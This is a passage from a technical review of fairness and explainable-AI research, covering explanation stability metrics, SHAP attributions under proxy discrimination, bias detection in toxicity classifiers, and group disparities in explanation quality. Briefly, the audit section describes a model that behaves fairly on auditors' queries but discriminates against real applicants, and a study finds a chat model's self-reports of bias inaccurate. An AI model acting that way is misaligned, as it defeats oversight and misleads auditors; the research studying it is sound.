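$F$ is the logit of the predicted class, and $\delta$ and $\rho$ limit how far the output and the input may move. A low value means a stable explanation. Adding random noise is a poor way to find suitable inputs because it often changes the predicted class. In one of their examples, noise of up to ±0.05 per pixel changed the class about half the time, and noise of up to ±0.06 did so 85% of the time. They instead train a generative adversarial network for each image, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from the original. An extra training term is meant to keep the logits close. This takes about 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and three minutes for a chest X-ray.

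Kiourti and colleagues trained two models on each of three data sets, stopping one model in each pair after only one or two passes through the training data.

| Data | Accuracy, well-trained model | Accuracy, badly trained model |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 69% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.9% | 56.9% |
| Chest X-rays | 94.5% | 76.5% |

A version of max-sensitivity that compares each image with its neighbours in the data set ranked the methods differently for the two models. Integrated Gradients was the least stable method on the good CIFAR-10 model but the fourth most stable on the bad one. On the X-rays, Guided Backpropagation fell from third place to last. OSR ranked the methods in the same order for both models each time.

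We would expect a measure of the method alone to give a consistent order, but other things could also produce one. The formula doesn't correct for the size of the attributions, so doubling them all doubles OSR, and a method whose attributions are always small would look stable on every model. A constant explanation would still rank first. SmoothGrad was the second most stable method according to OSR but the least faithful in a separate test, which correlated attributions with the effect of removing pixels.

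The limit on the logits is also weaker than the definition suggests. Kiourti and colleagues deliberately choose a large $\delta$, and use 5 for their example images. If the other logits stay the same, a difference of 5 changes the odds between two classes by a factor of about 148. As printed, the extra training term also penalises images whose logit has dropped by less than $\delta$, which pushes the scores apart up to the limit instead of holding them together. The experiments cover only images, so it is unclear how OSR would work for loan applicants.

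Even with a tiny $\delta$, a model can give two inputs the same score for different reasons. For example, a model that returns the larger of two features, $\max(x_1,x_2)$, gives the nearby inputs (0.51, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.51) the same score of 0.51. The gradient is (1, 0) for the first and (0, 1) for the second, and both are correct because the model has switched from one feature to the other. OSR would count this switch as instability in the method. Relative representation stability could allow for the switch if it shows up in the layer that the tester examines, but that requires access to the model's internals.

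## Can an explanation show that a model discriminates?

A regulator who suspects a bank of discrimination may ask for explanations of its decisions and look for race among the reasons. This works only if the explanations accurately reflect how fair the model is. In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) distinguish this requirement from whether an explanation method works equally well for every group.

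### A model that ignores race but uses postcode

Suppose a bank uses a model that approves every applicant from the north of a city and refuses every applicant from the south. The application form includes race, but the model doesn't use it. Half the applicants belong to group 0, and 80% of them live in the north. The other half belong to group 1, and 20% of them live in the north. The model therefore approves 80% of group 0 and 20% of group 1.

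Take an approved applicant from group 0. The model's output for her is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so SHAP has to divide 0.5 between race and postcode. The marginal version gives race 0, because changing race alone never changes the output, and gives postcode the full 0.5. In the conditional version, learning that she belongs to group 0 raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.8, and learning her postcode raises it to 1 whatever her race. Averaging over the two orders gives

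$$\phi_{\text{race}}=\tfrac12\big[(0.8-0.5)+(1-1)\big]=0.15,\qquad \phi_{\text{postcode}}=\tfrac12\big[(1-0.5)+(1-0.8)\big]=0.35$$

The approval rates are 80% and 20% whichever SHAP values are computed. A regulator who sees only the marginal values might clear the bank, while one who sees the conditional values might conclude that the model uses race as an input. Popoola and Sheppard write that SHAP divides credit between a protected attribute and its proxies even if the model doesn't use the attribute. This is true of conditional SHAP, the version they define, but not of marginal SHAP.

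The conditional values don't measure the gap in approval rates either. Race gets 0.15 for everyone in group 0 and −0.15 for everyone in group 1, a difference of 0.30, while the gap is 0.60. If the bank adds a column with the name of the district, which the model also ignores, the attribution to race shrinks to 0.10, because race then adds information only when it comes before both location columns, which happens in a third of the orders.

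A model can also give race a large attribution and still have equal approval rates. Suppose a second bank serves the same population and approves each applicant with probability

$$f=0.2+0.5z+0.3a$$

where $z$ is 1 for the north and $a$ is the applicant's group. The average is 0.6 in both groups, yet race has a marginal attribution of +0.15 or −0.15 for every applicant. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, reviewed 175 articles and point out that low importance for a protected attribute is neither necessary nor sufficient for group fairness. Some earlier work had treated it as a guarantee of demographic parity.

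The attribution to race is still evidence about the second bank, which treats two applicants from the same street differently because of their race. Someone who considers any use of race unfair would want to know this. But a regulator concerned about approval rates should compare those rates.

### Explaining the gap instead of the prediction

Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for fair machine learning*, apply Shapley values to the gap itself. They replace the model's output $f(x)$ with

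$$g_a(x)=\frac{(-1)^a f(x)}{p(a)}$$

where $a$ is the person's group, 0 or 1, and $p(a)$ is that group's share of the population. The average of $g$ over everyone is the mean output for group 0 minus the mean output for group 1. They compute each person's Shapley values for $g$, keeping the sign and the weight fixed by the person's real group, and average them over the population. The resulting contributions $\Phi_i$ add up to the parity gap:

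$$\sum_i\Phi_i=\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid a=0]-\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid a=1]$$

For the first bank, postcode contributes 0.6 and race 0. For the second, postcode contributes 0.3 and race −0.3, so the two cancel out. These are marginal values, which Begley and colleagues use in their formulas, although they call the conditional version more natural. The conditional version would split the first bank's gap equally between postcode and race, at 0.3 each.

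They tested the method on American census data, with a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The gap between men and women was 0.193. They then retrained the model so that sex no longer affected its output. The old and new models agreed on more than 98% of test cases, and the gap fell only to 0.184. The contribution of sex dropped to zero, while those of marital status and relationship rose. The contributions have to add up to the gap, so suppressing one could not hide it.

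However, anyone who has the predictions and knows each person's sex can find the gap without an explanation, by subtracting one average from the other. The Shapley values break the gap down by feature, which suggests where a developer should look. In the original census model, for example, marital status contributed most to accuracy and also heavily to the gap, so the developer has to decide whether its use is legitimate.

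Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026) add statistical tests to such breakdowns. *Shapley meets Rawls*, their paper, uses Shapley values both to define unfairness and to explain it. On census income data, they found that age, working hours and marital status generate unfairness between the sexes. Their test took less computing time than the usual method of repeated resampling.

Developers can also manipulate post-hoc explanations so that a discriminatory model looks fair. An auditor should therefore measure the gap directly even when the explanations look harmless.

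### Bias in hate speech detection

In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) studied models that label online comments as toxic or non-toxic. They trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, for the task, and prompted three small chat models, Llama3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, to do it. The comments came from two public collections and mentioned a race, gender or religion. The researchers asked whether attributions can detect biased predictions, identify the fairest of several models, and reduce bias during training.

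Wang and colleagues measured bias in a single prediction by replacing the words for one group with words for another, such as "black" with "white", and recording how much the predicted probability changed. They call this change individual unfairness. For each of 16 variants of common explanation methods, they then took the largest absolute attribution on any identity word and correlated it with individual unfairness. A high correlation means that the method gives identity words more weight when the prediction depends more on them.

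In a test with people, six annotators read 48 comments about race, saw explanations of the models' predictions, and rated from 1 to 5 how much each prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. The last column of the table shows how these ratings correlate with individual unfairness. The other two columns show the results of the automatic test for race on one of the collections.

| Explanation | Automatic, BERT | Automatic, Qwen3-4B | Human ratings |
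|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, signs ignored | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Attention weights | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Gradient times input, vector length | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Gradient times input, average | 0.30 | 0.17 | −0.08 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

Attention weights are numbers inside a language model that determine how much each word's representation depends on the other words. The models represent each word as a long list of numbers, and gradient methods give each number its own attribution. The two gradient rows differ in how they combine these attributions. Averaging them lets positive and negative values cancel out, whereas treating them as a vector and taking its length does not. For the plain gradient on BERT, this choice alone changed the correlation from 0.06 to 0.50.

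Wang and colleagues conclude that explanations can effectively detect biased predictions. This seems fair for BERT, but the best correlation on Qwen3-4B was 0.32, which corresponds to about 10% of the variance. Occlusion also does well partly because it resembles the measure of individual unfairness. It records how the output changes when a word is removed, while individual unfairness is the change when the word is replaced. An auditor who can query the model could make the replacement directly, which takes one or two extra predictions per comment, whereas occlusion took 4.2 seconds per comment on Qwen3-4B.

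Gradients identified unfair predictions better than asking a language model did. When asked whether bias had influenced its own answers, Qwen3-4B said yes for 86 of 4,000 predictions. Those 86 were less unfair than the rest, with an average individual unfairness of 0.07 percentage points compared with 2.59. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, flagged 399 predictions with an average of 4.42 points, compared with 2.35 for the others. Sorting the predictions by the gradient on identity words separated a top half averaging 5.02 points from a bottom half averaging 0.09. Part of this separation may reflect the model's confidence. When a model is almost certain, changing a word slightly or replacing it hardly affects the probability, so sorting by confidence might produce some of the same separation.

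The human test can't show that the explanations helped, because the annotators always saw an explanation when they rated bias. It suggests, though, that people and programs need different explanations. The vector-length version of gradient times input scored highest for interpretability, at 3.2 out of 5, and was among the best automatic detectors on Qwen3-4B. But when annotators used it, their bias ratings were nearly unrelated to the real bias.

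Explanations were unreliable for choosing the fairest model. Wang and colleagues ranked seven versions of each older model and four versions of each chat model by their average attribution to identity words on a few hundred comments. They then compared this ranking with the models' individual unfairness on new comments. No explanation method consistently did as well as measuring individual unfairness directly on the first set of comments. That direct measurement ranked the four versions of each chat model perfectly. The researchers suggest that methods for reducing bias also change how a model's attributions behave, which makes attributions hard to compare between models. Neither the explanations nor direct measurement on the first set did better than chance at predicting how the models ranked on gaps between groups in accuracy or error rates.

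To reduce bias, Wang and colleagues added a penalty for attributions to identity words during training:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\alpha L_{\text{debias}}$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual training error, $L_{\text{debias}}$ is the average attribution to identity words, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. They chose $\alpha$ separately for each measure of fairness. The results below are for race on BERT, in percentage points, with Integrated Gradients as the explanation method.

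| Measure | Ordinary training | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between groups in missed toxic comments | 8.9 | 2.1 |
| Individual unfairness | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Gap between groups in accuracy | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Gap between groups in false alarms | 1.0 | 3.3 |

The penalty greatly reduced one kind of unfairness but increased two others that had been small. Accuracy fell by at most one percentage point, from 79.0%. With other explanation methods too, the most consistent improvement was in missed toxic comments.

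In preliminary results, combining the penalty with rebalanced training data lowered individual unfairness for race to almost 0. The results cover only this measure, and a model that gave every comment the same label would also score 0.

### Do explanations help people notice unfair decisions?

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, showed 160 online workers a model's predictions of whether American defendants would reoffend. Each participant judged six cases, including two in which the defendant's race could be decisive, and saw one of four kinds of explanation. Two kinds were global and gave either the weight of each feature or statistics about each category of defendant in the training data. The other two were local and gave either the changes to a case that would reverse its prediction or the outcomes of similar defendants.

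Participants rated predictions as less fair when race was decisive, and local explanations widened this difference. The clearest contrast was between explanations listing the changes that would reverse a prediction and those listing the weights. With the first kind, participants could read that the prediction would have been different for a white defendant, which is hard to overlook.

The effect depended on participants' prior views about the use of race. The third who considered it fair or had no firm view did not rate the original model as less fair than one trained on data processed to reduce racial bias. An explanation can show that a model uses race, but people still have to judge whether that is wrong.

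Bias is harder to notice when it works through a proxy. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) asked people to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time, with help from a model they had deliberately biased against women. Some participants saw each applicant's gender. Others saw each applicant's university instead, and the model was biased against applicants from women's colleges. In each round of ten applicants, the model predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay on time.

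Explanations helped participants notice the bias when gender was listed, but not when the model used the university. In both cases, explanations made participants agree more with the biased predictions, even if they noticed the bias, so their own decisions became less fair.

Between the first and second rounds, Goyal and colleagues told participants that the model was biased, and told some of them which universities were associated with women. When the bias worked through the university, participants became more aware of it if they were told both facts, or if they were told only about the bias but also had explanations. They then predicted repayment for more of the disadvantaged applicants. However, somebody must have already measured the bias to know which facts to disclose.

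Overriding a biased model doesn't always make decisions fairer. Goyal and colleagues describe an experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues in which explanations that highlighted protected attributes made people think the model was less fair. People who thought the model was less fair overrode it more often, including when this made the outcome less fair.

These results cast doubt on much of what researchers have claimed. Deck and colleagues grouped the claims in the 175 articles they reviewed into seven types, including that explanations let people report unfairness, trace its sources and reduce it. They found that many of the claims were vague, gave no reason why using a protected attribute would be wrong, or overstated what the methods can do. They also question the aim of making people feel that a system is fair. In one study they cite, explanations raised participants' trust and fairness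 ratings even though the scenario had presented the model as unfair.

### Can an audit by queries certify fairness?

Popoola and Sheppard claim that post-hoc explanation methods are "structurally incapable of certifying procedural fairness". They argue that for any method that only queries the model, there is a fair model and an unfair one that receive the same explanations. In their proof sketch, the unfair model behaves fairly on the auditor's queries but discriminates against real applicants, so the explanations describe only the fair behaviour.

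This works only if the queries differ from real applications in a way the model can detect. Suppose the auditor instead submits the records of randomly chosen real applicants through the bank's ordinary channel. A deterministic model gives identical records the same output, so it can't treat the copies fairly and the originals unfairly, and the construction fails. The auditor can then estimate the gap in approval rates with ordinary statistics. With 1,000 applicants from each group and approval rates of 80% and 20%, the margin of error on the gap is about 3.5 percentage points at 95% confidence. The auditor could also change only the race on 3,000 randomly chosen applications. If the altered records also look real and no decision changes, the auditor can be 95% confident that race alone would change fewer than about 0.1% of decisions.

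Such an audit can show that a gap is below a stated size, for one population and one version of the model, with a known chance of error. It can still miss discrimination against a group too small to appear often in the sample.

LIME and marginal SHAP are more exposed to the problem than this simple audit, because some of their altered records are unlike any real application.

Popoola and Sheppard's statement of the result also has a problem. They call explanations fair if people with the same relevant features get the same distribution of explanations, whatever their group. But if a method gives each person the same explanation under both models, either both models meet this definition or neither does. The argument makes sense only if the unfairness lies in something the explanations don't capture, such as the model's behaviour on other inputs or its internal reasoning.

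For internal reasoning, the claim is correct if it is limited to methods that only query the model, even when the auditor can query every possible input. One model might approve applicants directly based on whether they live in the north. Another might use the postcode to predict each applicant's race, and then approve everyone it assigns to group 0. If it assigns everyone in the north to group 0 and everyone in the south to group 1, the two models give identical outputs for every input, so queries alone can't tell them apart. Methods that use activations or other internals might be able to, so the limit doesn't apply to all post-hoc explanations.

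Popoola and Sheppard's other argument is causal and doesn't depend on how the auditor chooses the queries. A test of counterfactual fairness needs a causal model, and data on real applicants aren't enough to determine which causal model is right, because each person appears in only one group. Full access to the internals of the bank's model wouldn't help, because the missing information is about how race affects people's lives.

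## Are explanations equally good and equally stable for every group?

A model can treat two groups alike while its explanations are worse for one of them. Dai and colleagues imagine a diagnostic model that relies on irrelevant features such as the hospital's name. The explanations show this for male patients, so doctors distrust the model and use their own judgement. For female patients, the explanations wrongly say that the model relies on fever and heart rate, so doctors accept its diagnoses and misdiagnose women more often than men.

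Explanation disparity is a difference between groups in the quality of the explanations their members receive. To test for it, researchers score each person's explanation and compare the groups' average scores.

### Five measures and 162 tests

Dai and colleagues used four measures that work for any model. Let $\phi(x)$ be the explanation for person $x$ and $h(x)$ the predicted probability. Prediction-gap fidelity is

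$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big|h(x)-h(\tilde x_j)\big|$$

where $\tilde x_j$ is a copy of $x$ with random noise in every feature except the $k$ with the highest attributions. If the explanation has found the features that matter, noise in the others should hardly change the prediction. So despite the name, a low value is good.

Instability and inconsistency measure how far the explanation moves:

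$$\text{instability}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_j)\|_1,\qquad \text{inconsistency}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\|\phi_0(x)-\phi_j(x)\|_1$$

For instability, $x_j$ is a copy of the input with noise added to every feature. For inconsistency, the input stays the same and the method runs again with a different random seed. If a doctor requests each explanation twice and ignores it when the two versions differ, the doctor would use explanations less often for a group with high inconsistency.

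The fourth measure, sparsity, counts the features whose attribution exceeds a threshold $t$:

$$\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\phi_i(x)>t]$$

As printed, this formula would not count an attribution of −0.30 for debt. Dai and colleagues don't consider a sparsity gap between groups a fault in itself, because the model may really use more features for one group.

For logistic regression, a linear model that passes a weighted sum of the features through an S-shaped curve to give a probability, they added a fifth measure called ground truth fidelity. It is the share of the explanation's top five features that are also among the five features with the largest weights in the model.

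They used three data sets, comparing men with women among German bank customers and among school students, and racial groups among American defendants. They trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each, and explained both with LIME, SHAP, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and MAPLE, which fits a simple model around the input as LIME does. They repeated this for five random splits of the data, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. For each measure, they compared the five resulting averages per group with a Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether one group's values tend to rank above the other's.

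| Measure | Significant gaps (p < 0.05) | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth fidelity | 2 | 18 |
| Prediction-gap fidelity | 11 | 36 |
| Sparsity | 11 | 36 |
| Instability | 5 | 36 |
| Inconsistency | 1 | 36 |
| Total | 30 | 162 |

Of the 36 combinations of method, model and data set, 20 had a significant gap on at least one measure. Integrated Gradients had gaps in 33.3% of its tests, SHAP in 29.6%, the plain gradient in 22.2%, LIME and SmoothGrad in 11.1% each, and MAPLE in 3.7%.

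### What do the 30 significant results show?

With only five values per group, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.008. Ten ranked values can be divided into two sets of five in 252 ways, and the most extreme result, with every value in one group above every value in the other, has a p-value of 2/252. Dai and colleagues ran 162 tests and did not correct for the number. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual limit of 0.05 by the number of tests, would require a p-value below about 0.0003, so no result could have met it, however large the gap between groups.

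Chance alone probably doesn't explain all 30. With samples this small, the only possible p-values below 0.05 are about 0.008, 0.016 and 0.032, so we would expect about 5 false alarms in 162 tests. But the tests are far from independent, because any two training sets share about 80% of their records and all six methods explain the same models. One accidental feature of a data set can therefore produce several significant results.

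Some of the gaps also have little to do with the explanations. In a logistic regression, the plain gradient ranks the features in the same order for everyone. Yet on the German data its prediction gap differed significantly between men and women, probably because the logistic curve is steepest near 50%. If noise raises the model's total by 0.2, a probability of 50% rises by 5.0 percentage points, while one of 90% rises by only 1.7. A group with more borderline applicants will therefore have a larger average gap.

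The only two significant gaps in ground truth fidelity were for SHAP and Integrated Gradients, both on the German data. For a linear model, these methods multiply each weight by the feature's distance from its baseline, so their rankings depend on the applicant. Rawal and colleagues think rankings should do this, but the measure penalises it. Integrated Gradients is also at the top of the list only because of sparsity, which accounts for five of its nine significant gaps. Without sparsity, it has four gaps in 21 tests, while SHAP and the plain gradient have five each.

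Dai and colleagues conclude that disparities are more likely when the model is complex, but their counts give this little support. On the four measures that apply to both kinds of model, 13 of 72 tests were significant for logistic regression and 15 of 72 for neural networks. They also observe that the gaps tended to be wider for neural networks, but the results for neural networks also varied more between the five runs.

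### How well do simple models imitate a black box for each group?

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, studied the same question at the same time with larger data sets. They treated an explanation as a simple model that imitates the black box, and defined its fidelity as how well its predictions match the black box's. If $F$ is the fidelity for everyone and $F_g$ the fidelity for group $g$, their two measures for $G$ groups are

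$$\Delta=\max_g\,(F-F_g),\qquad \Delta^{\text{group}}=\frac{2}{G(G-1)}\sum_{g<g'}|F_g-F_{g'}|$$

The first is how far the worst-served group falls below the average, and the second is the average gap between pairs of groups. The table gives the results for LIME in percentage points, where fidelity is the share of matching decisions.

| Prediction and groups | Black box | Worst group's shortfall | Average gap between groups |
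|---|---|---|---|
| High income, by sex | Logistic regression | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| High income, by sex | Neural network | 6.9 | 20.6 |
| Passing the bar exam, by race | Logistic regression | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Passing the bar exam, by race | Neural network | 21.4 | 12.2 |
| Death in intensive care, by sex | Logistic regression | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Death in intensive care, by sex | Neural network | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending, by race | Logistic regression | 0.1 | 0.3 |
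| Reoffending, by race | Neural network | 0.9 | 2.4 |

Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether the gaps were greater than zero across five runs. Almost any result would pass this test, because neither measure can be negative and any five positive numbers give a p-value of 1/32, or about 0.03. The sizes of the gaps are more informative. The income data had about 4,900 test cases, so chance would typically produce a gap of about one point between the sexes, far less than the reported 20.6. In the reoffending data, which had 615 test cases, a gap of 0.3 points amounts to one or two people.

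In the income data, the larger group had the worse explanations. That group fell short of the average by a third of the gap between the two groups, so it must make up two-thirds of the people, and most people in these data are men. Balagopalan and colleagues also report that the group with the worst explanations is not always the minority.

SHAP had no gaps between groups when it used every feature, but only because its attributions always add up to the model's output (a property called completeness), even when they divide credit badly among the features. When Balagopalan and colleagues limited the explanations to fewer features, as developers often do to make them readable, SHAP had gaps too, and LIME's grew.

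They also tested two global imitations, an additive model and a small decision tree. The largest shortfall was 13.5 points, for an additive model that imitated the neural network on the bar exam data.

Fidelity gaps matter for auditors who judge a black box $B$ by its imitation $E$. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that

$$\text{gap}(E)-\text{gap}(B)=\mathbb{E}[E(x)-B(x)\mid A=1]-\mathbb{E}[E(x)-B(x)\mid A=0]$$

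where "gap" is the average output for group 1 minus the average for group 0. If the imitation approves 5 percentage points too many in group 1 and 5 too few in group 0, a real gap of −60 points looks like −50. But errors in opposite directions cancel within a group. For the neural network on the income data, LIME matched the black box's decisions 20.6 points less often for one sex, yet the average errors differed by only 0.8 points. An auditor could get the approval gap nearly right from explanations that are wrong much more often for men.

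### Attempts to close the gap

To improve LIME, Balagopalan and colleagues fitted its local model once, gave more weight to the samples it got wrong, and fitted it again. This narrowed the gaps on three of the four data sets when the black box was a neural network, though some gaps of 1 to 2 points remained. For decision trees, they repeated records from smaller groups until all groups were the same size. This didn't help on most data sets, and it substantially widened the gap for the logistic regression on the intensive care data.

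Another approach was to retrain the neural network so that its predictions were more equal between groups. On the bar exam data, the average gap between groups in how often the decision tree matched the network's decisions then fell from 7.4 to 0.8 points. However, the network reduced the difference in predicted pass rates to about one point by predicting that over 99% of students would pass, which a tree can easily imitate for every group. The gap in AUC rose from 5.8 to 7.0 points. AUC here is the chance that the tree scores a random student whom the network passes above a random student whom it fails.

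Balagopalan and colleagues also simulated an admissions officer who sees a prediction of whether each applicant will pass the bar exam and an explanation of that prediction. Larger fidelity gaps led to larger differences between men and women in the accuracy of the officer's decisions. They estimate that this could mean over 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 applicants a year. But the simulation assumes that admissions officers respond to explanations the way people did in experiments on a different task.

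### Counting good explanations or averaging their quality

Zhao, Wang and Derr (2022), in *Fairness and Explainability*, proposed two measures that work with any quality score $q$. Ratio-based explanation fairness, $\Delta_{\text{REF}}$, compares how many people in each group get a good explanation. Value-based explanation fairness, $\Delta_{\text{VEF}}$, compares average quality. In their survey, Popoola and Sheppard write them as

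$$\Delta_{\text{REF}}=\big|P(q\ge\tau\mid A=0)-P(q\ge\tau\mid A=1)\big|,\qquad \Delta_{\text{VEF}}=\big|\mathbb{E}[q\mid A=0]-\mathbb{E}[q\mid A=1]\big|$$

where $\tau$ is the lowest score that counts as good.

The two measures can disagree completely. Suppose everyone in one group has a score of 0.81, everyone in the other has 0.79, and the threshold is 0.8. Then $\Delta_{\text{REF}}$ is 1, its highest possible value, while $\Delta_{\text{VEF}}$ is only 0.02. If the scores are 0.79 and 0.10 instead, nobody reaches the threshold, so $\Delta_{\text{REF}}$ is 0 and $\Delta_{\text{VEF}}$ is 0.69. An auditor who reports only $\Delta_{\text{REF}}$ would flag the harmless gap of 0.02 and miss the serious gap of 0.69.

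The original definitions differ from the survey's. Zhao and colleagues count an explanation as good if it is among the best $K$ percent in the whole population, and their $\Delta_{\text{VEF}}$ averages only those explanations. If the two groups in the example are equally large and $K$ is 50, the group with 0.79 has no explanations to average, and $\Delta_{\text{VEF}}$ is undefined. The original $\Delta_{\text{VEF}}$ also leaves out the people with the worst explanations, because they fall outside the top $K$ percent.

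Zhao and colleagues scored an explanation by removing the feature it ranked highest and checking whether a correct prediction became wrong. They then trained networks with a penalty for differences between the groups' internal representations, computed before and after this removal. The table compares these networks with ordinary ones, in percentage points averaged over five runs.

| Data | $\Delta_{\text{REF}}$, ordinary | $\Delta_{\text{REF}}$, with penalty | $\Delta_{\text{VEF}}$, ordinary | $\Delta_{\text{VEF}}$, with penalty |
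|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 4.5 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| German credit | 4.5 | 10.0 | 8.9 | 12.9 |
| Students, Portuguese course | 8.7 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Students, mathematics course | 9.6 | 6.1 | 4.2 | 4.0 |

The penalty reduced $\Delta_{\text{REF}}$ on three data sets but $\Delta_{\text{VEF}}$ on only one, and the results varied widely between runs. On the German data, it cut the gap in favourable predictions from 39.8 to 7.2 points, but both explanation gaps grew, even though Zhao and colleagues present their method as improving the fairness of predictions and explanations together.

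### GESD: comparing stability between groups

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *GESD*, compare how stable the explanations are in each group. Their measure, group-level explanation stability disparity, starts by averaging the SHAP and LIME attributions for each person:

$$\phi(x)=\tfrac12\big(\phi_{\text{SHAP}}(x)+\phi_{\text{LIME}}(x)\big)$$

A program then makes $N$ altered copies $\tilde x_i$ of the person's data by adding random noise to some features and replacing others with a baseline value. It explains each copy and calculates a stability score:

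$$S(x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{1+\|\phi(x)-\phi(\tilde x_i)\|_1},\qquad \text{GESD}=|\bar S_0-\bar S_1|$$

The score is 1 if the attributions never change and 0.5 if they always change by a total of 1. $\bar S_0$ and $\bar S_1$ are the average scores of the two groups. The alterations are supposed to leave the prediction nearly unchanged, but the published algorithm does not check this.

With more than two groups, GESD becomes the variance of the group averages, which is on a different scale. Two groups with scores of 0.9 and 0.7 have a GESD of 0.2. Adding a third group with a score of 0.8 lowers GESD to 0.0067, although the original two groups are as far apart as before.

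Popoola and Sheppard used GESD in FEU, a procedure that searches for neural network settings that balance AUC, equal approval rates and a low GESD. They compared FEU with three methods for making predictions fairer: adversarial debiasing, which also trains a neural network, and reductions and reweighing, which they applied to logistic regression.

| Data | FEU | Adversarial debiasing | Reductions | Reweighing |
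|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Students, Portuguese course | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Students, mathematics course | 0.004 | 0.07 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Reoffending | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.007 |

Reweighing had the lowest or joint lowest GESD on every data set, although it only gives training records different weights and doesn't use explanations. FEU, which optimises GESD directly, didn't beat it. Each GESD figure is a single value based on 100 sampled people, with no margin of error, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

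Popoola and Sheppard average SHAP and LIME because one method may miss a disparity that the other reveals. However, averaging can also hide a disparity. If noise raises SHAP's attribution for income by 0.1 and lowers LIME's by 0.1, the average doesn't move. The p-values for a difference in stability between groups in the reoffending data show both effects:

| Model | SHAP | LIME | Average of the two |
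|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| FEU | 0.25 | 0.008 | 0.002 |

For the reweighed model, LIME showed a significant gap, but the average did not. In their survey, Popoola and Sheppard cite 0.96 for SHAP and 0.002 for the average as evidence that combining methods reveals hidden disparities, but the first figure is for the reweighed model and the second is for FEU. An auditor should report the result for each method as well as the average.

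### MESD: intersecting groups

Comparing groups by race and by sex separately can miss a disparity that affects a subgroup, such as Black women. Suppose explanations have an average stability of 0.7 for Black women and white men, and 0.9 for Black men and white women. If the four subgroups are equally large, the average is 0.8 for each race and each sex, so neither comparison shows a disparity. Researchers call this fairness gerrymandering.

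*MESD* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) therefore compares every combination of protected attributes. Its metric, multi-category explanation stability disparity, begins much like GESD, but it first rescales the SHAP and LIME attributions so that neither dominates, and it measures changes by Euclidean distance.

MESD next calculates the average stability $S(g,y)$ for each subgroup $g$ and true outcome $y$, and later combines the averages across outcomes with the same weights for every subgroup. Otherwise, if explanations were less stable for people who default, a subgroup with more defaulters would look badly served for that reason alone.

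Dividing people so finely leaves some cells with very few members, whose averages are unreliable. MESD pulls these averages towards the mean $\bar S(y)$ of everyone with the same outcome:

$$\tilde S(g,y)=\frac{n}{n+\lambda}\,S(g,y)+\frac{\lambda}{n+\lambda}\,\bar S(y)$$

Here $n$ is the number of people in the cell, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly the cell's average is pulled toward the mean. With $\lambda=30$ and a mean of 0.75, an average of 0.65 moves to 0.725 in a cell of 10 people, but only to 0.659 in a cell of 300. This prevents false alarms, but it also makes a small group that really gets worse explanations look almost normal. In the reoffending data, the smallest of four subgroups had a stability of 0.65 before this adjustment, compared with 0.72 to 0.75 for the others. Popoola and Sheppard attribute the low figure to the small sample. An auditor can't tell from the adjusted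 figure whether they are right, and should report the original average with the number of people behind it.

The last step gives the most weight to the worst-served subgroups. Each pair of subgroups has a difference $D_{ij}$ and a risk $R_{ij}$, which is high if either subgroup has low stability:

$$D_{ij}=|S_i-S_j|,\qquad R_{ij}=1-\min(S_i,S_j),\qquad \text{MESD}=\frac{\sum_{i<j}\max(R_{ij}-\tau,0)\,D_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j}\max(R_{ij}-\tau,0)}$$

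The threshold $\tau$ is meant to keep only the riskiest pairs of subgroups, for instance the top 10%. On the reoffending data, the four stabilities reported for the reweighed model are 0.74, 0.85, 0.87 and 0.89. The three pairs that include the least stable subgroup all have a risk of 0.26. If $\tau$ is the median risk, only these pairs count, and MESD is the average of their stability differences (0.11, 0.13 and 0.15), which is 0.13. If $\tau$ is set to keep the top 10%, it equals 0.26, and every weight is zero. The same happens with any four subgroups, because the least stable one is always in half of the pairs. The reported scores are above zero, so the experiments must have used a much lower threshold or a calculation that differs from the printed formula.

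Popoola and Sheppard tested MESD on neural networks trained in five ways. UEF is a search like FEU, but it uses MESD instead of GESD. The table shows averages and standard deviations over five splits of the data.

| Training | Income (8 subgroups) | Reoffending (4 subgroups) | German credit (4 subgroups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0012 ± 0.0002 | 0.0156 ± 0.0293 | 0.0006 ± 0.0002 |
| Reweighing | 0.0013 ± 0.0001 | 0.0153 ± 0.0288 | 0.0007 ± 0.0002 |
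| Reductions | 0.0043 ± 0.0017 | 0.0163 ± 0.0088 | 0.0015 ± 0.0011 |
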